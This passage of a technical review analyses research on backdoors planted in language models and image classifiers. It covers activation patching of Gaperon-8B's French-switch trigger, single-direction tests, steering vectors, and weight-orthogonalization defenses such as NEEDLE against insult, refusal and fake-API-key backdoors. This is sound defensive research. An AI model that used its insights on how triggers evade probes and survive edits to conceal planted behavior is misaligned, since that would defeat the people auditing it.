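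The researchers interpret this as a signal in a subspace orthogonal to the natural French direction. However, a probe can also classify a vector as English when the signal isn't orthogonal to French. Suppose a vector has two entries, the first of which is positive for French and negative for English, and the English passage produces (−3, 0). If the trigger adds (0, 4), its signal is orthogonal to French, and the probe classifies the result, (−3, 4), as English. If the trigger adds (2, 4) instead, its signal has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the French direction, but the probe still classifies the result, (−1, 4), as English. The low probabilities show only that the trigger doesn't add enough in the French direction to outweigh the English passage before it.

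A better test would measure how far the trigger moves the probe's score, because the score can change a lot without visibly changing the probability. A logistic probe turns a score of −10 into a probability of 0.00005 and a score of −6 into 0.0025, and both look like zero on a plot.

Orthogonality would also not be very surprising. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so almost any two unrelated features are nearly orthogonal. If the middle layers only signal that the trigger is present, and the model converts that signal to French later, a French probe would probably miss it.

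The researchers also tried to measure the angle directly. At each layer, they subtracted the last-token vector of an English sentence from that of its French counterpart, and averaged the differences over the 30 pairs to get a French direction. They measured how well the pairs agreed by the average cosine similarity between their differences. Agreement was highest at layer 1, fell through the middle layers, and partly recovered at layers 22 to 25. Kulumba and colleagues consider the direction meaningful only at layers 0 to 5. For layers 16 to 29, where the signal is most hidden from the probes, they write that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments, which show that the signal exists but don't show its direction. The abstract states the orthogonality without this caveat.

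The caveat may be too strong. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared French part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3. Two differences then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But averaging 30 of them shrinks the unrelated part to 3/√30, or about 0.55, and the average has a similarity of 0.88 with the shared part. So a usable French direction can exist even when the individual differences have little similarity to one another, which would explain how the probes still recognize French text at these layers. Projecting the trigger's effect onto the probes' directions would be a fairer test than either of the two in the paper.

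Kulumba and colleagues warn that a defense that looks for language-like activations in the middle layers would miss this backdoor. That seems right, but the signal can be found by other means. At layer 15, Antoun and colleagues found a single sparse-autoencoder feature that separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly. The same feature was also the best detector of the German trigger, so it seems to mark a trigger rather than a language. When they removed their selected features at this layer, the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82% to 3%. However, they already knew the trigger and had trained that autoencoder on data enriched with it.

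### The final MLP

In the third phase, the MLP of layer 31 converts the signal into French. Copying its output at the last position from the triggered run into the corrupted run gives 62% recovery, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. The attention of layer 17 has the next-largest effect, at 22%, but with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers tried removing layer 17's attention output, knocking out its heads one by one, and patching its attention. None of these reliably stopped or produced the switch, and the researchers suspect that the layer matters only for some prompts.

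As a control, they patched MLP outputs between runs with shuffled tokens. The logit difference stayed between −1.01 and −0.76 no matter which layer they patched, so the large effect at layer 31 depends on the intact trigger.

The 62% means that placing this one output in an otherwise corrupted run closes 62% of the gap. Such recoveries can't be added up as shares of a total, because the MLPs of layers 5 to 30 each had a negative recovery, between −5% and −20%, and those 26 layers add up to −130% or lower. Kulumba and colleagues nevertheless add 62% and 22% to get about 84%, and attribute the other 16% to small distributed contributions and interactions.

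The researchers attribute the negative values to the method, since a single triggered output doesn't fit with the corrupted activations around it. They also conclude from the lack of positive values that no MLP in these layers contributes constructively to the signal. The mismatch weakens that conclusion because it could also hide a helpful contribution. The necessity test, which replaces each MLP's output in a triggered run with its corrupted value, would have been a useful second check.

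This kind of test also favors the last layer, because its output goes straight into the vector from which the model computes the logits, while anything restored earlier still has to pass through corrupted layers. The result shows where French words gain most of their lead, but the output language could be determined before layer 31.

### What the bottleneck test could show

Kulumba and colleagues describe the whole circuit as a pipeline through a single position. They tested this by running the model on triggered prompts and replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from the corrupted run, after one layer at a time. Mitigation, the share of the gap removed, was above 100% at every layer. They conclude that no parallel route runs through other positions.

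Some of this result was certain in advance. The model computes its logits from the vector at the last position, so replacing that vector after the final layer gives 100% mitigation for any behavior. The finding that corrupting the last position at layer 31 stops the trigger is close to this case.

The earliest layers have a different problem. The trigger ends the prompt, so the last position holds the trigger's ninth token. Replacing that token's vector after layer 0 or 1 damages the trigger itself, much as misspelling its third word would. Mitigation would therefore be high at these layers even if the signal later took several routes.

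The test is informative in the middle layers. If the researchers corrupt the last position after layer 10, the trigger's first eight tokens remain intact, and heads in later layers could copy the signal from them again. The switch to French still fails, so the model has no such backup. But a head's attention depends on the vector at its own position, so a head in layer 17 that normally copies something from the earlier trigger tokens may not attend to them once that vector is corrupted. The result shows that the model needs the last position's state at every layer. It doesn't show that this state holds all of the trigger's information.

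A second test corrupted the trigger positions from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting the first eight tokens together had almost no effect, and adding the ninth raised mitigation to about 108%. This rules out the possibility that heads in the last few layers copy from the earlier tokens. The test doesn't cover layers 8 to 27, where the attention-blocking experiment suggests that the trigger positions may still matter.

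Both Gaperon patching studies put the trigger directly before the predicted word, as the poisoned training texts did, so the last position both holds the end of the trigger and predicts the next word. Placing ordinary English words after the trigger would separate these two roles. If the model still switched to French, researchers could see whether the signal stays at the last trigger token until a later position uses it or moves forward through the added words. The studies also locate the signal only for the first French token. Each later token is predicted from a new position, where the French already written may be enough to keep the model in French.

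Corrupting the last position is too blunt a defense because the vector there contains everything the model will use to choose its next word, including the passage's topic and grammar. Kulumba and colleagues report that corrupting it can produce nonsense with every method they tried, and they did not measure the damage to the model's ordinary French.

### Noise compared with ordinary words

Six of the ten outputs the researchers read after replacing the trigger with noise were degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. The corrupted run is supposed to represent a model that continues in English, so they repeated three of their measurements with a milder corruption. They replaced each trigger token's embedding with that of one of 50 common English words, such as "the" or "of", and compared the two methods on 30 prompts.

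The choice between noise and ordinary words changes the baseline for every recovery percentage. The median logit difference was about 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 in the run corrupted with noise, and −2.4 in the run corrupted with ordinary words. The gap is therefore 5.5 − (−0.9) = 6.4 with noise and 5.5 − (−2.4) = 7.9 with ordinary words. A patch that raised the logit difference by 4.0 would recover 63% of the gap with noise and 51% with ordinary words.

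The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 31 and for the MLP of layer 31. In the bottleneck test, mitigation was about 95% with ordinary words and more than 100% with noise. The excess seems to come from degenerate activations that push the model away from French more strongly than English text does.

At layer 3, restoring the last position gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with ordinary words. According to Kulumba and colleagues, the noise leaves the heads in layers 4 to 7 with meaningless input, so those heads can't use the restored vector. With ordinary words, the restored signal survives.

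This difference affects the first phase more than the researchers acknowledge. When the other trigger positions contain words like "the" and "of", nothing there can supply the trigger, so the 47% must come from what the last position already contains at layer 3. Nearly half of the signal has then arrived before the steep rise at layers 4 and 5, although Kulumba and colleagues list that rise among the findings that don't depend on the corruption method. The earlier timing also agrees better with Lasnier and colleagues' result of about layer 4, which they got with fake Latin phrases that keep the text coherent.

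The head-by-head results are also open to doubt, because the researchers used noise and did not repeat the tests with ordinary words. The results cover layers 3 to 6, where the noise distorts most. A head restored on its own passes its signal to later heads that are also attending to noise, so the 3% ceiling may be too low. If much of the assembly happens before layer 3, some of the most important heads may be in layers that nobody searched head by head.

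### Two studies of the same trigger

Lasnier and colleagues found a few strong heads, mostly late in the network, while Kulumba and colleagues found many weak ones near the start. The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects a patching result.

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger compared with | Ten fake Latin phrases of the same length | Random noise, with ordinary words as a check |
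| Score | Change in the log probability of the first French token | Recovery of the French–English logit difference |
| Patched value | The head's average output over all triggered prompts | The head's output on the same prompt with the trigger |
| Heads patched singly | All 1,024 | 128, in layers 3 to 6 |
| Prompts | 1,000, from after the training cutoff | 100, from the pretraining data |

The most important difference between the studies is which heads they tested. The head-by-head search covered only layers 3 to 6, so it couldn't have found the strongest late heads for French, in layers 27 and 30, and the studies don't contradict each other there. Kulumba and colleagues also patched the attention output of whole layers, and layer 17 stood out. It stands out in Lasnier and colleagues' heatmaps too, and they single out its head 26 as one of two heads active for both the French and the German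 trigger. Because two different methods agree, layer 17 is more likely to have a real role, even though the follow-up tests were inconclusive.

The contrast could explain why one ranking contains few early heads. A head that responds to any Latin phrase can stand out when the real trigger is compared with noise, but not when it is compared with fake Latin. Some of the weak early heads may therefore be general-purpose heads for reading unfamiliar words. The shuffled-token control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also destroys the words. Patching the same 128 heads between real and fake triggers would show how many are specific to the backdoor.

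The scores are harder to reconcile because a change in log probability has no fixed ceiling, while recovery is a share of a gap. We therefore can't rank a head from one study against a head from the other. The choice of patched value probably matters less, because an early head that responds to the trigger should produce much the same output after every passage, and averaging would preserve that output.

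The two studies suggest that many heads gather the trigger in the first few layers, and that a few late heads and the final MLP produce French. Neither study patched the connection between the late heads and the MLP, so it is unknown whether those heads feed it. Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared French heads from the 8B model with almost no effect on its French continuations, so the MLP may get most of its signal without them.

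The three-phase description rests on one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues left out Gaperon's German trigger because their patching curves for it were noisy, and they suggest that the model knows too little German for their methods to identify the backdoor's circuit. But Godey and colleagues found that the German trigger works almost as often as the French one in this model. Lasnier and colleagues also saw its signal form cleanly at the last trigger token in the early layers, and Antoun and colleagues cut German continuations from 92% to zero by removing features at layer 15. The German backdoor can evidently be traced, so the problem may be the French–English measures that Kulumba and colleagues adapted for German.

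## July 2025 to October 2026: Testing whether one direction carries the backdoor

The bottleneck test on Gaperon-8B replaced the whole vector at the last position, so it can't show whether the trigger's signal takes up one of the 4,096 dimensions or several hundred. Since July 2025, researchers have tested more directly whether a single direction is enough to turn a backdoor on or off.

In the strongest results, removing one direction per layer from the weights of two chat models lowered the attack success rate from about 99% to between 0% and 15.5%, depending on the backdoor. However, the removed directions seem to carry mainly the planted output, so the edited models may still recognize the trigger.

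### Five tests for a single direction

A claim that one direction carries a backdoor should pass five tests:

- Adding the direction to the activations on untriggered inputs causes the planted behavior.
- Projecting it out on triggered inputs (directional ablation) stops the behavior.
- Random directions do neither.
- The model's ordinary answers survive the edit.
- The results hold on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find the direction.

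A comparison with random directions is fair only if the random change is as large as the real one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out removes almost nothing, and nearly any candidate direction would look special by comparison. A better control subtracts a random vector as long as the component removed by the real ablation.

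Held-out prompts matter because activations have several thousand dimensions. With only 100 triggered and 100 untriggered prompts, some direction will separate the two groups perfectly even if the trigger has no effect. A difference in means is less flexible, but it still picks up peculiarities of the prompts used to compute it.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied several of these tests to a behavior unrelated to backdoors, in which a model's answers derail. The researchers fitted a direction at layer 40 on each half of their data and, separately, projected each direction out at all 80 layers. Derailments fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9 with one direction and from 23 to 5 with the other. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time but left the behavior intact. Because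 some derailments remained, the researchers concluded that the direction carries most but not all of the behavior.

### A constant vector that acts as a backdoor

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw conclusions not stated in their training data. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities may work out which city it is. The researchers found that in each of several such tasks, fine-tuning amounted to adding nearly the same vector to the activations for every input. They could also train such a vector directly, without fine-tuning.

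In one of their tasks, a backdoor, Gemma 3 12B had to choose the riskier of two options when the prompt contained a trigger and the safer one otherwise. The researchers trained a single vector and added it to the output of one MLP layer at the last token before the answer. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, but the model chose correctly on nearly 100% of examples held out from training.

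A constant vector contains no information about the prompt, so it cannot by itself make the backdoor behavior depend on the trigger. The researchers suggest that this dependence comes from attention. The vector changes the query at the last token, and the changed query can make a head attend to the trigger if the prompt contains it.

Suppose a head's query at the last token is (2, 0). Ordinary tokens have the key (1, 0) and the trigger has the key (0, 1), so an ordinary token scores 2 and the trigger scores 0. In a prompt with two ordinary tokens and the trigger, the softmax gives the trigger a weight of about 0.06 (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$). If the constant vector changes the query to (2, 5), the trigger scores 5 and its weight rises to 0.91. In a prompt without the trigger, the ordinary tokens still score 2 each, so the head's output stays the same. If the trigger's value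 vector happens to push towards risk, the head copies that push to the last token, but only when the trigger is present.

To test this, the researchers replaced the query vectors at the last token with those of the model without the added vector. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. The vector therefore acts through attention at the last token, although the experiment doesn't show which heads are involved or what they copy. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

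This result doesn't fit the first of the five tests. The vector makes the model sensitive to a trigger it could already tell apart from other text. It represents neither the trigger nor the risky choice, because adding it to an untriggered prompt is supposed to leave the answer safe. A difference in means taken right after the vector is added would miss it, because both groups of prompts contain the vector and it cancels out.

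The researchers don't report testing random vectors on the backdoor task or checking the model's other abilities. Their evidence that fine-tuning learns a nearly constant vector also doesn't cover this task. As with Lamparth and Reuel's rank-2 matrices, the vector's success doesn't show that poisoned training makes the same change. In one of the researchers' other tasks, five training runs produced vectors with little similarity to one another, so a vector that works need not be the only one.

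Wang and colleagues found that the model with the vector did worse than the original model on the backdoor task's final test, which tests whether the model can report that it has a backdoor. Fine-tuning with LoRA failed in the same way. The success is therefore limited to prompts like those in training.

### Image classifiers and weight orthogonalization

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran a more conventional test on image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the model predicts the label from that token's final state. A backdoor makes the model assign a particular label, the target class, to any image that contains the trigger.

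The researchers assumed full knowledge of the trigger. They took pairs of training images, one with the trigger and one without, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They did this once for the class token alone and once for all tokens, which gives a separate vector for each token. Then they added the resulting vectors to the activations of clean test images and subtracted them from those of triggered ones.

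Across 33 models in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time, adding the class-token vector sent 68% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it restored the right label for only 21% of triggered images. Using the vectors for all tokens raised these figures to 94% and 54%. But those vectors differ from one position to the next, so the better results aren't evidence for one direction in the residual stream. The researchers did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers at once, either of which might have improved both sets of results.

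The effect also depended on the kind of trigger. For a fixed pattern, the all-token vectors worked best in the earliest layers, before attention had combined the pieces of the pattern. In those layers, triggers that vary from image to image were harder to imitate with a constant vector. Subtle triggers tended to reach the class token in earlier layers than visible patterns did, perhaps because the model can detect a subtle trigger in each patch separately.

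The researchers also edited the weights. Weight orthogonalization changes a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along a unit vector $\hat r$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W.$$

A component's output is $Wz$ for some internal vector $z$, so it is a linear combination of the columns of $W$. The formula applies directional ablation to every column, so the new output has no part along $\hat r$. Editing the embedding matrix and every attention and MLP output matrix this way keeps the direction out of the residual stream. The edit is permanent, so the model needs no intervention while it runs.

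This worked much better than steering. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The next table shows the results by attack for models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The last two columns show recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. The researchers don't state which class they measured, but it appears to be the target class.

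| Attack | Trigger | Success before | Success after | Triggered images labeled correctly after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch | 78.7% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 91% | 70% |
| TrojanNN | Patch | 99.7% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 90% | 0% |
| Blended | Pattern over the whole image | 99.5% | 53.9% | 22.8% | 92% | 81% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 75.8% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 75% | 14% |
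| SSBA | Faint pattern specific to each image | 98.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | Fewer colors | 98.2% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 73% | 38% |

The edit removed every attack except the blended attack on CIFAR-100. The blended pattern covers the whole image, so the model may detect different parts of it with different features, and a single vector could miss some of those features. That can't be the whole explanation, since the edit removed the blended attack on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes.

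After the edit, the TrojanNN model recognized none of the clean images in this class (0% recall), but overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points because the class is one of 100. If the class is the target, the removed direction contained much of what the model uses to assign that label to any image. The edit would then have stopped the backdoor partly by impairing the model's ability to output the target label. The damage varies, however. For TrojanNN on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned, recall fell only from 92% to 88%.

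The direction therefore passes the ablation test in nearly all cases and the addition test in some, on images the researchers hadn't used to compute it. They report no comparison with random directions. They also say the method isn't a practical defense because it needs the trigger. An image classifier is a much simpler case than a chat model because it outputs only one label from a fixed list.

### Editing one direction per layer in chat models

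Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, used weight orthogonalization on language models. Their method, NEEDLE, also requires the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but not a clean copy of the model or the poisoned training data. They planted three backdoors in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, two chat models with about 4 billion parameters each. The backdoors made the models answer "You are stupid!", refuse harmless requests, or insert a fixed, fake API key into code. Each backdoor had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a phrase such as "Current year: 2024".

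The contrast that gives the direction goes like this:

1. Take 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and let the backdoored model answer all of them.
2. After each layer, average the residual stream over all the tokens of an answer, and then over the answers in each group.
3. Subtract the untriggered average from the triggered one, remove the part of the difference that lies along the untriggered average, and scale the result to length 1.

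This gives a backdoor direction $b$ for each layer. For the refusal backdoor, this contrast would largely measure refusal, because only the triggered answers are refusals. The researchers therefore generated an answer to the untriggered prompt and had the model process that answer after both the triggered and untriggered prompts. Because the answer is the same in both cases, any difference comes from the trigger.

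Removing $b$ from the weights also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that mediate refusal. NEEDLE therefore protects a four-dimensional refusal subspace at each layer, spanned by the perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of $R$. It edits the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b.$$

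The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace. Subtracting along $u$ can't change what the matrix writes into that subspace, and dividing by $\lVert u\rVert^2$ makes the subtraction large enough to remove everything the matrix writes along $b$.

Suppose $b$ is (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the column is (5, 0). The column's component along $b$ is 3. Plain orthogonalization gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which cuts the refusal component from 5 to 3.2. For the protected edit, $u$ is (0, 0.8) and $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is 0.64, so the new column is (5, 0) − (3 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (5, −3.75). Its component along $b$ is 5 × 0.6 − 3.75 × 0.8 = 0, and its refusal component is still 5.

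The protected edit is larger than the plain one by a factor of $1/\lVert u\rVert$, or 1.25 in this example. For Qwen's refusal backdoor, $b$ has an average similarity of 0.86 to the refusal subspace, so the protected edit is about twice as large. Each edit also changes the input to later layers, so the researchers worked through the layers in order. At each layer they fitted a correction to the MLP's output matrix that brings the refusal part of the activations back towards its original value.

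The table gives the results on 200 triggered prompts per backdoor. Ability loss is the average relative drop on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model gives harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Model and backdoor | Trigger | Success before | Success after | Ability loss | Harmful answers |
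|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | BadMagic | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% | +5.8 |
| Gemma, insult | Year | 100.0% | 0.5% | 1.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma, refusal | BadMagic | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | +9.1 |
| Gemma, refusal | Year | 100.0% | 6.5% | −0.7% | +4.3 |
| Gemma, API key | BadMagic | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | +0.9 |
| Gemma, API key | Year | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |
| Qwen, insult | BadMagic | 100.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | +4.0 |
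| Qwen, insult | Year | 100.0% | 1.0% | −1.0% | −28.5 |
| Qwen, refusal | BadMagic | 97.5% | 11.5% | 0.1% | +2.5 |
| Qwen, refusal | Year | 99.0% | 15.5% | 1.5% | +1.7 |
| Qwen, API key | BadMagic | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, API key | Year | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | −2.0 |

The refusal backdoor is the hardest to remove, as we would expect, because its planted output is a refusal and the method protects refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples with the trigger inserted, which uses the same knowledge as the method, reduced this backdoor to 0.5% in all four cases. But it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points and left the API-key backdoor at 84% or more.

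An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of several phrases, such as "sorry" or "as an AI", so a reworded refusal would still count. This avoids the problem that made Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector look so effective. For the API key, only the exact planted string counts, so a model that inserted a slightly different fake key would score 0%. The four perfect API key results would be more convincing if someone had read the generated code. The researchers also did not report how often the edited models answer triggered prompts well.

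Ordinary performance fell only slightly on average, though scores on single tests changed by up to 4.4 points. The models' predictions on untriggered prompts changed much less than under the fine-tuning defenses. The safety results were weaker. Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 15.9% in one case. Qwen's rate fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because of the single drop of 28.5 points. Without that outlier, it rose by about 1.2 points.

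Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can largely capture backdoor behavior. But their edit removes 23 directions, one for each edited layer, and they don't report how similar those directions are. The result therefore supports one direction per layer more clearly than one direction for the whole network. It also holds without LoRA, whose low-rank weight changes might have favored a compact backdoor. When the researchers planted the insult by training all the weights, NEEDLE still lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% in Gemma and to 2% in Qwen.

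The researchers scored the edit on prompts they had not used to find the directions, but they never added a backdoor direction to untriggered prompts. They ran random controls only for the refusal directions. These controls matter because a random change can also reduce refusals. Ablating Gemma's main refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 95.3% to 48.4%, while an equally large change along a random direction lowered them to 72.7% in one case.

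Random edits of the same size seem unlikely to cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3% and leave ordinary answers almost unchanged. The appendix also includes a partial control, in which the researchers computed the direction from different tokens and applied the plain edit to the same layers. Gemma's insult backdoor still worked 100% of the time with the direction from the last prompt token, 78.5% with the direction from the first answer token, and 5.5% with the direction from all the answer tokens. An arbitrary edit to these layers is evidently not enough to disable the backdoor.

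### Recognizing the trigger and producing the output

The same control suggests that the successful direction may represent the insult rather than recognition of the trigger. At the last prompt token, the model has read the trigger but hasn't yet written anything. A direction that represents recognition of the trigger should be present there, and removing it should weaken the backdoor. In Gemma, removing the direction computed at that token did nothing, while removing the one computed from the answer tokens worked. When the answer is "You are stupid!", those tokens are the insult, so the contrast picks up whatever the model represents while it insults someone. Qwen fits this reading less well, because removing the direction computed at its last prompt token lowered the rate to 9%.

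Kim and colleagues also translated the directions into words with the Jacobian lens, which uses average slopes over many inputs to estimate how a vector at one layer changes the final scores of words. The insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the API-key direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET". The lens was computed from the original models, in which "BadMagic" has no connection to insults, so these words suggest that the directions contain the planted output itself. Gemma's API-key direction also gave the fragments "Bad" and "MAGIC", so it seems to contain some recognition of the trigger too.

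The contrast for the refusal backdoor uses the same answer in both groups and leaves out the planted words. The refusal signal in Gemma was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than the insult's. This also suggests that a large part of the insult's signal may well come from the insulting words, although the two behaviors differ in other ways too.

Antoun and colleagues count a feature as a detector if it separates triggered inputs from others, and as a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the planted behavior or adding it causes the behavior without the trigger. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, adding a single feature's direction made 95% of untriggered English prompts continue in French. With autoencoders trained on the same data, removing all the selected features lowered the trigger's success by at most 38 points. Adding the direction therefore reliably produces French, but the trigger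 can still work without the selected features. For German, the best direction found with that data caused a switch on only 7% of prompts.

Even if removing the output direction stops the planted behavior, it leaves in place whatever recognizes the trigger. NEEDLE doesn't edit layers 1 to 11, and in the layers it does edit, it removes only one direction from what each matrix can write. At layer 30 of Gemma, the trigger had moved the activations by about 39 standard deviations along the insult direction. The edit returned them to their untriggered position along that direction, but their refusal component stayed higher than on untriggered prompts, so the model's state still depended on the trigger.

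The same would probably be true of Gaperon if someone removed a French direction from its middle layers, where the trigger's signal takes a form that French probes don't detect. Defenses for image classifiers can leave a backdoor in place. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses that reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, but other patterns still activated the backdoor more than 90% of the time.

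Training a probe to detect the trigger in the edited model would show directly how well the model still recognizes it. Fine-tuning the edited model on a few poisoned examples would be another check. If the backdoor came back much faster than it forms in a clean model, the edit would have removed only the last step between the trigger and the behavior. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a removed backdoor can be relearned.
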